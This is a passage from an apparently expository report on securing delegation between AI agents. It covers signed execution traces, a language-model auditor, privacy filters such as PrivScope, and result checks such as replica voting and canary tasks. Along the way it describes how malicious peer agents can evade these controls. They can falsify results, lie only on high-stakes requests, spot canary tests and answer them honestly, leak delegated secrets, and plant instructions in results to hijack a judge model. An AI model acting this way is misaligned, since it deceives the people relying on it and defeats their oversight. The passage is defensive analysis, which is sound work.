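| The summary is complete and correct | Neither |

A valid signature shows only that someone signed with the company's key and that the text hasn't changed since. An attacker who has stolen the key can also produce a valid signature. If a subcontractor supplied a false paragraph before the text was signed, the signature covers that paragraph too.

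Proof of authority can fail in a similar way when only the agent that receives a subtask signs the record of who delegated it, as in many designs. Liu and Yu point out that a thief with that agent's key can then claim to be working for any delegator whose earlier record is public. They recommend that both sides sign each handover. In their tests, only this design rejected the false claim, though it also fails if the attacker has both keys. The design added little delay. A small live workflow averaged 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without any signed evidence.

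A signature does not show that the summary is true, because the company's software can sign a false summary as easily as a correct one. *Vouchsafe* (2026), which describes a system of signed tokens, acknowledges that an issuer can make deceptive claims in valid tokens. Even an honest agent's credential does not guarantee its work. Otsuka and colleagues note that verifying what an agent is cannot establish what it will do, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input.

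More thorough certification does not necessarily help. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes tested profiles for agents and for the platforms that host them, but the platform profile covers only containment and "says nothing about whether any particular agent's work is good." Audit logs often have the same gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording who called whom, with what authority and with what outcome, but its example log allows only three outcomes: completed, failed or rejected, so the false lawsuit summary would be recorded as completed.

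Even if a summary is false, the company's signature on it helps the firm, because the company can't easily deny later that it sent that exact text.

### The Verified Execution Trace

A log that an agent keeps about itself is weak evidence because an attacker who controls the agent can also control the log. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the services an agent uses should sign receipts for what it did. A court database, for example, could sign a receipt for each filing the research company opened. If there were no receipt for the missing lawsuit, the firm would know the company had not opened that filing there. But a full set of receipts would not show that the company reported the filings honestly, and the scheme works only with services that agree to issue receipts.

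Laws and colleagues designed the Verified Execution Trace for systems such as AgentNet. The agents themselves produce this record, and later agents cannot secretly change it.

The user starts by signing a message that contains the task, a task number, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it. The agent at step *i* does its share, then signs the message

*m*ᵢ = (ID, *t*ᵢ, *i*, *D*, *A*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ₊₁, *c*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *P*, *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁)).

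Here ID is the task number, *t*ᵢ the time, *D* the deadline, *A*ᵢ the sender and *A*ᵢ₊₁ the recipient. *c*ᵢ is the work done in this step, *r*ᵢ is the work that remains, and *P* is the list of permitted agents. The last item is the hash of the previous message. The agent adds its signed message to the earlier ones and sends the whole trace to the next agent.

The recipient checks the sender's signature, and preferably every earlier signature and hash. It confirms that it is the intended recipient, that it and the sender are both on the permitted list, and that the deadline and list match what the user signed. It rejects a message that is late, out of order or a repeat of a step it has already accepted. The final agent signs the result and returns it to the user with the full trace, which an auditor can recheck.

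If the third agent changes what the first one reported, the altered message no longer matches the first agent's signature, and its hash no longer matches the one the second agent signed. The third agent would need both of the other agents' keys to fix these mismatches. If it deletes the second agent's message, the first agent's message names a recipient that never replies, and the step numbers have a gap. If it swaps two messages, the hashes no longer match and the step numbers are out of order.

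The end of a chain needs separate protection because no later message contains its hash. Muruaga warns that someone could delete the latest entries from a hash-chained log undetected unless the latest hash is also recorded elsewhere. Laws and colleagues address this for finished tasks by requiring the last message to contain the result and name the user as recipient.

The main theorem is that an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting the auditor to accept a trace that contains a message an honest agent never signed, or that changes the message an honest agent was replying to. A second theorem is that if an agent signs two different messages for the same step of the same task and the auditor obtains both, the messages prove that the agent is malicious. A third is that if a task misses its deadline, at least one of the two agents at the last recorded handover is malicious.

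When a recipient rejects a message because the signature fails, the auditor cannot tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the recipient is lying about it. The auditor therefore blames the pair, and Laws and colleagues prove that at least one of them is malicious.

These proofs assume secure signatures and hashes, public keys that belong to the right agents, honest users, a trusted auditor and malicious agents that do not collude. They also assume that messages between honest agents always arrive and honest agents always respond in time. In practice, machines crash and networks fail, so a missed deadline is a reason for suspicion rather than the proof that the theorem describes.

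The trace also records only what agents send through the system. An honest agent will refuse a task if it is not on the permitted list, but a malicious one can privately send a copy of the task to an outsider without signing anything.

### An auditor for lies that follow the rules

None of the theorems covers an agent that follows every rule and signs a false answer. To catch one, someone has to read the trace and judge what the agents wrote. Laws and colleagues use a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, for this. For each step, they give the model the task the agent received, the part the agent chose to do, its result and the work it passed on. They also give the model the number of steps and the total time, and it must name the malicious agent.

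In tests on traces from the 13 attacks described earlier, the whole system averaged 98% recall and 83% precision. Recall is the share of cases in which the agents it flagged included the real attacker. Precision gives full credit for flagging the attacker alone and half credit for flagging the attacker together with an honest agent. Most of the gap between recall and precision comes from four attacks that the signature and hash checks caught while the task was still running. Those checks always flag a pair of agents, so their precision is 50%. On the other nine attacks, the language model identified the right agent about 97% of the time.

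The model did worst on false intermediate results, the attack most like a misleading lawsuit summary. It named the right agent in 83% of these cases, and still only 88% when Laws and colleagues gave it a description of each possible attack.

These results depend heavily on the instructions. The prompt includes the statement "Exactly one agent in the conversation is an adversary", a description of the attacker's possible goals, and an instruction to name an agent even if none looks obviously malicious. With an older prompt, written to find out who made a mistake, average recall on seven of the attacks was 64%, compared with 96% for the new prompt. The older prompt's recall for false intermediate results was 49%. Each team had only four agents, so random guesses would be right at least a quarter of the time.

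Laws and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for runs without an attacker. An auditor model that follows their prompt will accuse an honest agent on every such run. They answer that users need the auditor only when something seems wrong. But honest agents make mistakes too, and in their tests the gpt-6.1-sol team got 9% of tasks wrong with no attacker present.

Suppose a team handles 1,000 tasks and a malicious agent falsifies an intermediate result in ten of them, a number invented for illustration. At the measured success rate, these attacks would spoil about four answers, while honest mistakes would spoil about 90. If the user audited every wrong answer, the auditor would correctly name the attacker three or four times and wrongly accuse an honest agent about 90 times. A higher attack rate would improve the balance, but the auditor's finding is still better treated as a lead to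 investigate than as proof of guilt.

The tests also leave out some difficult cases, including collusion, where a second malicious agent supports the first one's account. The traces come from attacks on a system that had no auditor, so the attackers had no reason to try to mislead one.

The lawsuit summary may also be harder to audit than the benchmark tasks, where a false statement can contradict facts that other agents hold. If the firm sends the whole lawsuit subtask to one research company, the trace contains only a request and a summary, so an auditor without access to the filings has nothing to compare the summary with.

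### Blame after the fact

An audit after the task cannot retrieve leaked data or undo the harm. If the target's name leaks and its share price rises, knowing exactly who received the name will not lower the price. The auditor identified the attacker in every test case in which one agent extracted another's memories, but only after the attacker had asked for them. An honest-but-curious peer is harder to catch because it can keep a copy of the payload without sending any message that a trace would record.

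Supporters can reply that the record protects the next delegator. A company that wants repeat business has a reason to act honestly if its signature will connect it to a false result. Repetition also helps when the auditor can blame only a pair of agents, because a malicious agent will keep appearing in blamed pairs while its honest partners build up clean records with everyone else. Laws and colleagues suggest using a reputation scheme to combine this evidence over time.

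Detection deters cheating only if a peer loses enough when it is caught. Suppose a peer can gain *G* by cheating once, the chance of being caught is *p*, and the loss if caught is *L*. A peer that cares only about money will be honest when *pL* > *G*. If it can replace its identity for almost nothing, *L* is little more than the value of its reputation, and a new peer has no reputation to lose. *G* can be very large, because a peer paid a small fee to summarize some lawsuits could learn the name of an acquisition target, which could be worth millions to a trader.

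Creating a new key pair takes a fraction of a second. Otsuka and colleagues add that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it, and that nobody can enforce a rule of one identity per copy without some link to particular hardware. Liu and Yu's protocol relies on a registry that admits only approved operators, and they state that it offers no protection in an open system where attackers can register themselves.

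Tying each key to a person or company would make cheating riskier. Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built yet, requires a named human to approve every credential. The firm could also insist on a contract with a registered company, which it could sue. This might be enough to deter a legal research firm with an office and a licence to lose, but it would do less to deter a shell company set up to sell one secret. It would also shut out many of the small, anonymous peers that an open network is supposed to make available.

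Deterrence also fails when an attacker has hijacked an honest company's agent, because the company takes the blame for the false summary. The threat of blame may lead the company to invest in better security, but it gives the attacker no reason to stop.

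## The case for keeping secrets out of the request

If the firm never sends the name of the acquisition target, no peer can study, sell or leak it. Nor can subcontractors the firm has never heard of, or an attacker who breaks into an honest peer a month later. A signed record may show which peer leaked a name, but only after the leak. Contracts, audit records and reputations are meant to influence what a peer does with data it already has. Withholding the data works however the peer behaves, and the only other protection that does is encrypted computation, which lets a machine work on data it cannot read.

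Keeping secrets out of the request may also make poisoned results less likely. A malicious peer that saves its false answers for important jobs has to recognise those jobs, and a request to fix a date function looks like thousands of others if it doesn't mention an acquisition. This precaution doesn't help against a lazy peer or one that returns bad answers to everybody.

Protection depends instead on the delegator, which has to identify what to remove, usually with a small language model. Anything it misses is sent unchanged.

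*PAPILLON* (2024) calls this problem privacy-conscious delegation. A user has a trusted weak model and an untrusted stronger one, and wants the best possible answer while revealing as little as possible to the stronger one. Chatbot users type the private details themselves, but an agent assembles the request, partly from its memory of earlier jobs, so the user may never see what it sends.

### Over-disclosure and how PrivScope limits it

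*PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes information in the payload as over-disclosed if the subtask doesn't need it, or needs it only in a less specific form. The paper describes three ways this happens. An agent may carry over information from an earlier task, such as the free afternoons it looked up to schedule a client meeting. It may include irrelevant context, such as a date of birth in a search for clinics. Or it may give too much detail, such as a full address when the neighbourhood would do.

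PrivScope is a program that runs on the user's device and edits each payload before it goes to a cloud model. For example, someone with a toothache might ask an agent to find a dentist.

PrivScope first splits the payload into units. It looks for exact matches with the user's stored profile, uses fixed patterns to find items such as phone numbers and dates, and runs a general language parser over the rest to find items such as symptoms and clinic names. It stores names, contact details, insurance numbers and payment details in a table that never leaves the device. It labels every other unit with its type and its source, which can be the current request, the agent's memory or unknown.

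A small local model then reads the remaining units together and decides which ones the cloud model needs in order to find dentists. Anything it is unsure about stays on the device. The source label can override this decision. A unit from memory may leave only if the request explicitly depends on it, as when the user asks to avoid last year's dentist. A unit of unknown source never leaves, because the agent may have inferred it or made it up.

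PrivScope replaces what is left with the least specific form that works. A location can be given as a region, city, neighbourhood or exact address. "Tooth pain" can become "dental concern" or just "health concern". Developers find the right level in advance by trying sample tasks with the vaguest form and adding detail until the cloud model returns something usable. Doing this during a real task would send the cloud several versions of the same request.

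When the list of dentists comes back, the agent locally ranks them by distance from the real address, checks them against the insurance plan and the calendar, and completes the booking form with the exact values from the local table.

### The medical-booking test

Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 invented requests to find medical appointments, which a language model wrote around prepared facts such as a skin condition or a night shift. The local model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, ran on a laptop, and editing took about three seconds per request.

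Without protection, 17.7% of the sensitive facts in the user's profile reached the cloud, and PrivScope reduced that to zero. It also lowered the re-identification score from 64.3% to 23.1%. Seeam and colleagues measured this score by giving an attacker model only the edited payload and asking it to guess the private values. A second model gave full credit for an exact guess and half credit for a partial one. The score therefore measures how much private detail an attacker can recover, not how many people it can identify.

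The zero applies only to the profile. In 88% of tasks, at least one sensitive fact still reached the cloud, compared with 96% without protection. Some of those facts may have been necessary, since a search for a skin specialist has to mention skin. The paper also reports that 92% of tasks revealed a fact from the profile or from earlier jobs. Those tasks are a subset of the 88%, so their share cannot be higher, and at least one of these figures does not match its stated definition.

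The test also included Presidio, Microsoft's tool for redacting personal information, and a simple prompt asking the local model to rewrite the payload with privacy in mind.

| Treatment of the payload | Re-identification score | Task success, GPT-4o-mini | Task success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Task success, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 87% | 89% | 9% |
| Presidio | 29.3% | 73% | 63% | 1% |
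| Rewriting prompt | 39.6% | 86% | 85% | 6% |
| PrivScope | 23.1% | 82% | 84% | 17% |

PrivScope reduced task success by five points on two of the models. Success rose on Claude Haiku 4.5, but from a base that was very low because the model often gave general health advice instead of naming clinics. Seeam and colleagues suggest that exact addresses and the names of past providers had been triggering refusals.

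A task counted as a success if at least two of three judge models judged that the reply contained something the user could act on. The judges did not have to check whether the clinic was a good choice. With PrivScope, GPT-4o-mini's replies included only 54% of the providers it had named without PrivScope, and Gemini's included 70%. Part of that difference may be chance, since a model can name different clinics when asked the same question twice.

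All three cloud models are old, and newer ones might cope better with vague requests or be better at guessing what is missing. Seeam and colleagues also assume that the cloud provider is honest but curious, and they send it one message per task. A malicious peer can ask for more, as the research assistant in Unit 42's demonstration did with its clarifying questions. The delegator would then have to filter each of its replies as strictly as the original request.

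### Redaction, rewriting and placeholders

Redaction tools look for types of information, such as names and card numbers, and mask them wherever they occur. But whether a detail should be sent to a remote model depends on the task. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a peanut allergy, which is relevant when the model suggests snacks for a hike but not when it writes a script to rename files.

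Fixed patterns also miss secrets in unusual places. In *PlanTwin*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave cloud models 60 planning tasks containing planted secrets. Pattern-based redaction let through 16.5% of the sensitive items overall, but 88% in the coding tasks, because it missed passwords and database addresses written directly into the code. A redaction tool run over the date parser before sending it to a peer could miss secrets in the same way.

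Rewriting is more flexible. A local model reads the request and writes a less revealing one. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) cites PAPILLON's own finding that its rewriter kept the quality of the answer on 85.5% of queries while leaking 7.5% of the private information. But when *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to agents that use tools, it leaked more than 85%.

PAPILLON's 7.5% is a poor guide to what an agent would leak. It comes from single chat messages and a local model with 8 billion parameters, while Yuan and colleagues used a model with 4 billion and tasks that involved details such as order numbers and reservation codes. An agent cannot look up an order without its number, so a rewriter that prioritizes task success tends to leave the number in.

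Even a model trained to remove private details from requests leaves a lot of private information in them. Huang and colleagues trained a small model with a reward that fell to its minimum if any unneeded private detail survived, and otherwise rose with the share of needed details it kept. Their automatic measure, which relied on word matching, found leaks in 8% of the model's rewrites of general requests. When GPT-4o-mini judged a sample of rewrites and also looked for paraphrases, inferences and revealing combinations of clues, it flagged 68.4%. Combinations were the most common problem, at 39.6%. The judge may have been too strict, but word matching clearly misses much of what a reader could work out. The rewriter also sometimes invented details, such as a pet Chihuahua for the patient in one medical question.

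Placeholder substitution keeps the structure of the request and hides the values. If Alice asks what she will have left after paying her rent, the cloud model receives the labels BALANCE and RENT without the amounts. It replies with an instruction to subtract RENT from BALANCE, and Alice's device does the calculation with the real numbers. In the system that Yuan and colleagues built, a local model only proposes which values to hide. Ordinary code replaces them and keeps replacing them in every later message, even if the local model fails to flag them again or an attacker has taken it over.

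On two customer-service benchmarks, this system leaked about 11% of the values the user had asked to protect, averaged over two privacy settings. Pattern-based masking with the same cloud model leaked 49% and 37%. On GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions, pattern-based masking leaked slightly less than this system, 16% against 20%. These figures count only values that appear word for word. The labels also reveal something, since a request about BALANCE and RENT is clearly about somebody's finances. Yuan and colleagues treat that as information the cloud needs.

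### Hiding the purpose and dividing the work

The purpose of a request is often what needs to stay secret. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority that wants help sharing out scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even if the authority removes every name and number, the request still suggests an emergency. Across 100 tasks with the sensitive values removed, the cloud model's first guess at what the user was doing was right 93% to 99% of the time, about as often as when the values were left in.

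A delegator can hide the real request among decoys. With 20 decoys, the cloud model identified both the setting and the operation on its first guess only 3% to 4% of the time. But this method used more than 30 times as many tokens (the chunks of text providers bill for) as just removing the values.

Wang and colleagues propose disguising the task instead. Their system, PriCon, turns the hospital problem into a mathematical one, finds a different problem with the same solution, and presents that as a problem about routing traffic through a computer network. The local model keeps the key for translating the answer back. When PriCon disguised both the setting and the operation, the cloud model's first guess was almost never right, but this used about seven times as many tokens as removing the values. Every method tested, including sending the request openly, solved all the tasks, so the test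 was too easy to show whether a disguise lowers quality.

Dividing a job among peers is another way to hide its purpose. Xu and colleagues propose splitting a secret into *n* shares, any *k* of which are enough to rebuild it, and releasing information in stages. They report that this reduced over-exposure between agents. Splitting a secret this way suits an access code that several agents guard together, but not a question, because a peer needs a company's full name to look up its lawsuits.

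A delegator can more easily divide the work by topic. The firm could send its questions about Portuguese pensions, import duties and warehouse leases to three peers, using separate accounts, so that none of them sees the combination that points to the target. This fails if the peers share an owner or tell each other what they received. It also lets more parties see part of the work, and sending copies of a subtask to several peers to check their answers increases the exposure further.

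### Keeping credentials at home

The delegator can keep access tokens out of the payload by having the peer propose actions, which the delegator then carries out with its own keys. In PlanTwin, the cloud model receives a list of objects with general descriptions, such as "code file, authentication module, restricted", instead of the files themselves. It also receives a menu of permitted operations, such as running a security audit on an object, and returns a plan made of those operations.

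A program on the user's machine, the gatekeeper, checks that each step's operation is allowed for that kind of object. It consults a human when the rules require it, runs the operation on the real data, and removes sensitive details from the output before it reaches the cloud model.

The gatekeeper also limits what the cloud can learn over many requests. Each object *o* has a disclosure budget τ(*o*). If *B*(*o*) is the cost of everything revealed about the object so far and Δ is the cost of the next release, the gatekeeper allows the release only when

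*B*(*o*) + Δ ≤ τ(*o*).

Revealing that an object is a code file counts as 0.5 against the budget, revealing its role counts as 2, and revealing a link to another object counts as 3, because links make an object easier to recognise. Yu and colleagues chose these values by judgement and say the budget is a practical rule, not a mathematical guarantee. In their tests, none of the planted secrets reached the cloud, which is expected because the format has no room for free text.

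This arrangement keeps the keys safe but creates another risk. The delegator's keys may give access to everything, whereas a narrow token would limit what the peer could do. If the delegator carries out whatever the peer proposes, it becomes the confused deputy described earlier. So the delegator still has to apply the limits on authority that Muruaga and others recommend, in this case to its own actions. The arrangement is also slower, because each action needs a message in each direction.

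### Does withholding make the answers worse?

Many details matter only when the delegator acts on the answer, so it can leave them out of the request without making the answer worse. A dentist search doesn't need the patient's insurance number, though the booking form does. Leaving out details that do bear on the question can make the answer worse, and the delegator went to a stronger model because its own was not good enough.

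| Kind of task | Without protection | With protection | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning steps (score from 0 to 1) | 0.843 | 0.808 | Yu and colleagues |
| Finding a clinic (GPT-4o-mini) | 87% | 82% | Seeam and colleagues |
| Medical exam questions | 79.5% | 66.7% | Huang and colleagues |
| Retail customer service | 89.8% | 58.5% | Yuan and colleagues |

The figures support the reply for planning and searches. Yu and colleagues tested planning with the model Kimi K2.5, scoring only whether it chose the expected operations, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pattern-based redaction scored 0.887 on the same tasks, higher than sending everything, so small gaps on this test probably mean little. The best small model scored 0.567 without the cloud, so the cloud model was still well worth consulting.

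They support the objection when the private details are the evidence. In a medical exam question, the answer depends on the same symptoms and history that look sensitive. A local model alone got 60.7% of these questions right, so the best protected method, at 66.7%, kept only about a third of the benefit of asking GPT-4o directly. Some of that loss may come from the small local model that wrote the final answer, but Presidio, which used GPT-4o's answer unchanged, scored only 64.2%. With PAPILLON's rewriter, the same local model scored 49.2%, worse than it did alone.

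The retail result is stronger evidence against the reply. Here the device could restore every hidden value before acting, so in principle the cloud model lost nothing it needed. Accuracy still dropped from 87.7% to 69.3% when the system began hiding standard identifiers such as names, emails and dates, and to 58.5% when it also hid things like products. Perhaps a model that sees only the label DATE cannot tell whether a customer is still within the returns period. Accuracy did stay stable under tighter privacy rules on GAIA with one way of organising the planning, but Yuan and colleagues used only 20 GAIA tasks, and their description of the system's accuracy as stable does not fit the retail benchmark.

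Dividing the work between device and cloud improved retail accuracy so much that the fully protected version roughly matched the 59.6% that the same cloud model scored alone with no protection. Hiding the values still lowered accuracy by about 31 points compared with dividing the work the same way and leaving them visible.

### The parser and the lawsuit search

The date parser suits this approach well. The coding peer needs only the function and some dates that make it fail. Those dates don't have to be real, so the firm's agent can invent some in the same format as the ones in the contracts. Before sending them, it should run the faulty parser on them to check that they cause the same failure. When the repaired function comes back, the agent tests it locally on the real contracts. If it fails on any of them, the agent invents another date with the same problem and sends that.

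A little information still gets out. If the dates have Portuguese month names, the peer learns that somebody is reading Portuguese documents. That is harmless on its own, but the firm should avoid sending its question about Portuguese pensions to the same peer.

The lawsuit search is different because whoever searches has to know which company to search for. A placeholder would make the request meaningless, and any vaguer description would have to cover many companies, all of which the peer would then have to search for. The disguises in *Ask Without Telling* don't help either. Wang and colleagues say their method is a poor fit for questions whose answers depend on the particular subject, such as the effects of a named drug.

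Decoys would partly hide the target company. The firm could ask for the lawsuits against twenty companies and throw away nineteen of the summaries, at roughly twenty times the cost. It would have to use the same nineteen decoys every time. If it drew new ones at random from a pool of 500 for each request, an average of only about 0.7 decoys (19 × 19 ÷ 500) would appear in both of the first two requests, and the target would quickly stand out.

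The firm can at least choose who receives the name. A legal research peer could write a search plan for an unnamed company, listing which courts to check and what to look for, and the firm's agent could run the searches through its own account. The court database would then receive the name, but not the plan or the reason for the search. However, the peer could not use any information it has about the company. Yuan and colleagues report the same limitation in their system, where a cloud model planning a trip cannot use its information about a place whose name is hidden. This could be serious for a lawsuit search, because a good researcher might remember that the company was sued under a former trading name.

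The agent also needs the filings summarized. If the firm's own model isn't good enough, the agent could replace the company's name in each filing and send the text to a peer. But the filings are public, so a curious peer could search for one distinctive sentence and find the original, which includes the name.

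## The case for checking every result

Keeping secrets out of a request does little to stop a peer from returning a bad answer, and a signature on the answer shows only whose key signed it. Another approach is to check the result itself. If the firm runs the repaired date parser on its own contracts and every date comes out right, it can use those dates whether the code came from a large software company or an individual with a laptop.

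The main argument for checking every result is that one check covers many causes of failure. A test for wrong dates works the same way whether the peer was careless, malicious or under an attacker's control. Checking also lets the delegator use peers it knows nothing about, although it does not protect the payload sent to them.

### Replicas and quorums

Scientists who ran large computations on strangers' machines faced this problem long before AI agents did. SETI@home, which searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations, launched in May 1999 and had about a million active participants at its peak. Some of the results their computers returned were wrong. *SETI@home* (2025), the project's account of its data analysis, attributes these errors to overheated or overclocked hardware, bugs in some versions of the program, and volunteers who hacked the system to get credit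 for jobs they had not done. Credit mostly brought a higher place on a leader board, so even small rewards can tempt people to cheat.

In 2005 the project moved to BOINC, an open-source platform that many scientific projects use to share work among volunteers. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes how the platform checks results. The server sends copies of each job, called replicas, to two unrelated computers. If the two outputs agree, the server accepts them. Otherwise it sends the job to a third computer, and so on, until the required number of outputs (the quorum) agree or it reaches a limit.

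Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars (the spinning remains of dead stars), used a quorum of three in its first year and two after that. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), the matching results must come from machines with different owners. This stops volunteers from confirming their own false results with a second computer, unless they sign up under a second name.

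Two computers that run the same job correctly can give slightly different numbers because their processors round differently. Each project can supply a function that checks whether two results are close enough. SETI@home accepts frequencies that match to within 0.1 Hz. In some physical simulations, the rounding differences grow until the outputs no longer match. For these, BOINC can sort computers into groups whose members compute identical results and send every replica of a job to the same group.

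Replicating every job at least halves the useful work the volunteers' machines can do. To reduce this loss, BOINC counts how many results in a row each computer has had confirmed. Once the count passes a threshold, the server replicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. Anderson says this can keep the error rate low even with malicious volunteers. But the error rate is an average over all jobs, so it is a better measure for a search through millions of recordings than for an acquisition, where a peer could build up a good record and then lie about one lawsuit while barely changing the average.

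Comparing replicas also can't reveal a fault in a program that all the machines share, since they would all return the same wrong output. The SETI@home team looked for such faults by running the program on made-up recordings with known signals hidden in noise, and on a real recording of the Voyager 1 spacecraft.

### How often a majority is wrong

Suppose three peers each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, and that wrong peers all give the same wrong answer. Any two wrong peers can then outvote the third. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single peer. With five peers, the majority's error rate falls to 0.9%.

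BOINC's method of starting with two peers and adding a third only if they disagree gives the same 2.8% error rate. The first two disagree 18% of the time, so this method uses an average of 2.18 peers per job instead of three.

The delegator will accept fewer errors if wrong answers tend to differ from each other, because two peers will rarely agree on the same one. Voting helps less if the peers tend to fail on the same jobs. In the extreme case, a vote among three peers is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single peer.

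Saboteurs can also agree in advance on what false answer to give. Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives the approximate error rate of voting as

ε ≈ (*cf*)ᵐ,

where *f* is the fraction of peers that are saboteurs, *m* is the number of matching results required, and *c* is between 1.7 and 4. Raising *m* reduces errors quickly when saboteurs are rare. When a fifth of the peers are saboteurs, Sarmenta estimates that getting the error rate down to one in a million would make the computation more than 32 times slower. On an open network where anyone can create new peers, *f* depends on how many an attacker can afford to run.

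### Canary tasks

A delegator can avoid duplicating every task by mixing in canary tasks, whose answers it already knows. If a peer gets one wrong, the delegator drops that peer and redoes the peer's earlier work.

Suppose 10% of tasks are canaries and a peer falsifies 20% of its tasks at random. The chance that any one task is both a canary and falsified is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the peer goes undetected on each task with probability 0.98. It goes undetected across 100 tasks with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

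The peer falsifies nine real tasks for every canary, so on average it still returns nine false answers to real tasks before the delegator catches it. The delegator needs a record of what each peer did so that it can discard the bad work. Discarding it is simple enough with radio data, but harder once other work depends on a false answer.

Checking a random share of a peer's work in this way is called spot-checking. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2001), the paper that introduced it to volunteer computing, explains that voting reduces errors exponentially but requires all work to be done at least twice, while spot-checking reduces them only in proportion to the amount of work. If the delegator can ban the peers it catches, the error rate stays below roughly

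(1/(*qne*)) × (*f*/(1 − *f*)),

where *q* is the share of tasks it checks, *n* is the number of tasks each peer does, and *e* is about 2.718. With 10% of tasks checked, 50 tasks per peer and 10% saboteurs, the limit is about 0.8%, and the computation takes about 11% longer. Voting with a quorum of two would leave an error rate of 2.8% and take at least twice as long.

The ban is essential, though, because a saboteur that does only ten tasks and then rejoins under a new name raises the limit to 10%, which is no better than having no checks.

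Sarmenta also combines the two methods. The system estimates the probability that each result is correct from how many peers agree on it and how many spot-checks those peers have passed. It keeps rechecking until the estimate reaches a chosen threshold. In simulations with 200 peers, a fifth of them saboteurs, this achieved an error rate of one in a million while slowing the work by a factor of about three, instead of more than 32.

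*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) covers paid work, where a participant may claim money for jobs it skipped. The organiser secretly computes the answers for a few inputs in the participant's share, then asks the participant which inputs produce them. To be sure of finding them all, the participant has to work through the whole share. This works well for searching a large range of numbers, but not for summarising a lawsuit, because there is no such range to search.

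The 13% figure assumes that the peer can't recognise canaries and falsifies results at random. If a peer can recognise them, it can answer them correctly and falsify only other results, so the canaries never catch it. It may recognise a canary because the task has been repeated or looks neater than real work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated, which suggests that a peer's model might spot a canary too.

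A peer that lies only when it matters can escape detection without recognising canaries. If it falsifies one task in 100, chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that the task isn't a canary. If it waits for a request about an acquisition target, it is safe unless the firm has planted a canary that looks like such a request. The firm could do that by asking about a company whose lawsuits its lawyers already know, but the peer might see that the company was acquired last year and guess that the request is a test. Canaries are much better at measuring how carefully a peer does ordinary work than at catching selective lies.

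### What changes with language-model agents

Two computers running the same SETI@home program on the same data should return nearly the same numbers, but two honest agents summarizing the same lawsuits will choose different words and perhaps different details. Even one agent can vary from run to run. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, cite a benchmark of customer-service tasks on which systems that sometimes succeeded were much less reliable when they had to succeed on every repeated trial. Disagreement between two peers' results is therefore weak evidence that either peer is dishonest.

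The delegator can avoid part of this problem by asking for fixed fields, such as the court, case number, filing date, amount claimed and current status of each lawsuit. Its software can compare those fields directly and ignore the wording around them.

Fixed fields don't help when a subtask has no single right answer. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, where success depends on somebody's preferences. Two good lawyers may also disagree about how much a lawsuit should worry a buyer, because that is partly a matter of judgement.

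Agents also take actions that affect other people. Running a SETI@home job twice wastes some electricity, but if two peers both carry out an instruction to buy shares, the firm buys twice as many as it wanted. Actions that nobody can undo, such as trades and emails, have to be checked before they happen. This is another reason to have the peer only propose actions and the delegator carry them out.

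### Which checks to try first

Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the observed state of the system with what the delegator asked for, rather than asking the same model whether it succeeded. By that standard, a delegator should generally prefer the checks near the top of this table.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The result works on the tested cases | Faults in other cases, hidden extra behaviour |
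| Recomputing | The delegator gets the same answer | Mistakes in a method that both used |
| Opening cited sources | The sources exist and support the claims | Anything the peer left out |
| Comparing replicas | Other peers gave the same answer | Shared mistakes, collusion |
| Asking a model to judge | The result looks right to that model | Plausible falsehoods, instructions aimed at the judge |

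This order is based on what each check examines, not on measured false-accept rates (the probability that a check passes a wrong result). Those rates would vary with the task, and a thorough comparison of replicas could easily be better than a poor set of tests.

Tests come first because they are easy to repeat and the delegator can run them on its own machine. Some tests don't require known answers. For example, Anderson notes that a physical simulation should conserve energy, so a project can reject a result that doesn't.

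Recomputing can be more thorough than testing, but it may take as much computation as the original work, and the delegator may have sent the work out because it couldn't do it well. Recomputing makes most sense for a random sample, or when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, checking two factors of a large number by multiplying them is much easier than finding them.

Opening sources often takes little effort too, and it ties each claim to evidence the peer didn't write, which replicas don't do.

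A model that judges only the returned text has the least evidence to work with. It may notice that a summary contradicts itself, but if the summary is consistent, nothing in the text shows that a date is false. Laws and colleagues' auditor did worst on this kind of error. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a malicious peer can put instructions in its result that take over the model checking it. A model judge is still useful for rejecting obviously poor work before the delegator spends money on better checks.

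### Contract-first decomposition

Some subtasks, as first written, fit none of these checks well. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a rule called contract-first decomposition, under which the delegator may hand out a subtask only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the output would be too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the delegator keeps dividing the subtask until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. The two sides agree on the check before the work starts.

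For example, "assess the target's legal risks" is impossible to check as it stands. The firm's agent could divide the task into finding the lawsuits in each court, recording the status of each one and adding up the amounts claimed. The agent could then check the addition exactly and compare each status with the court's records.

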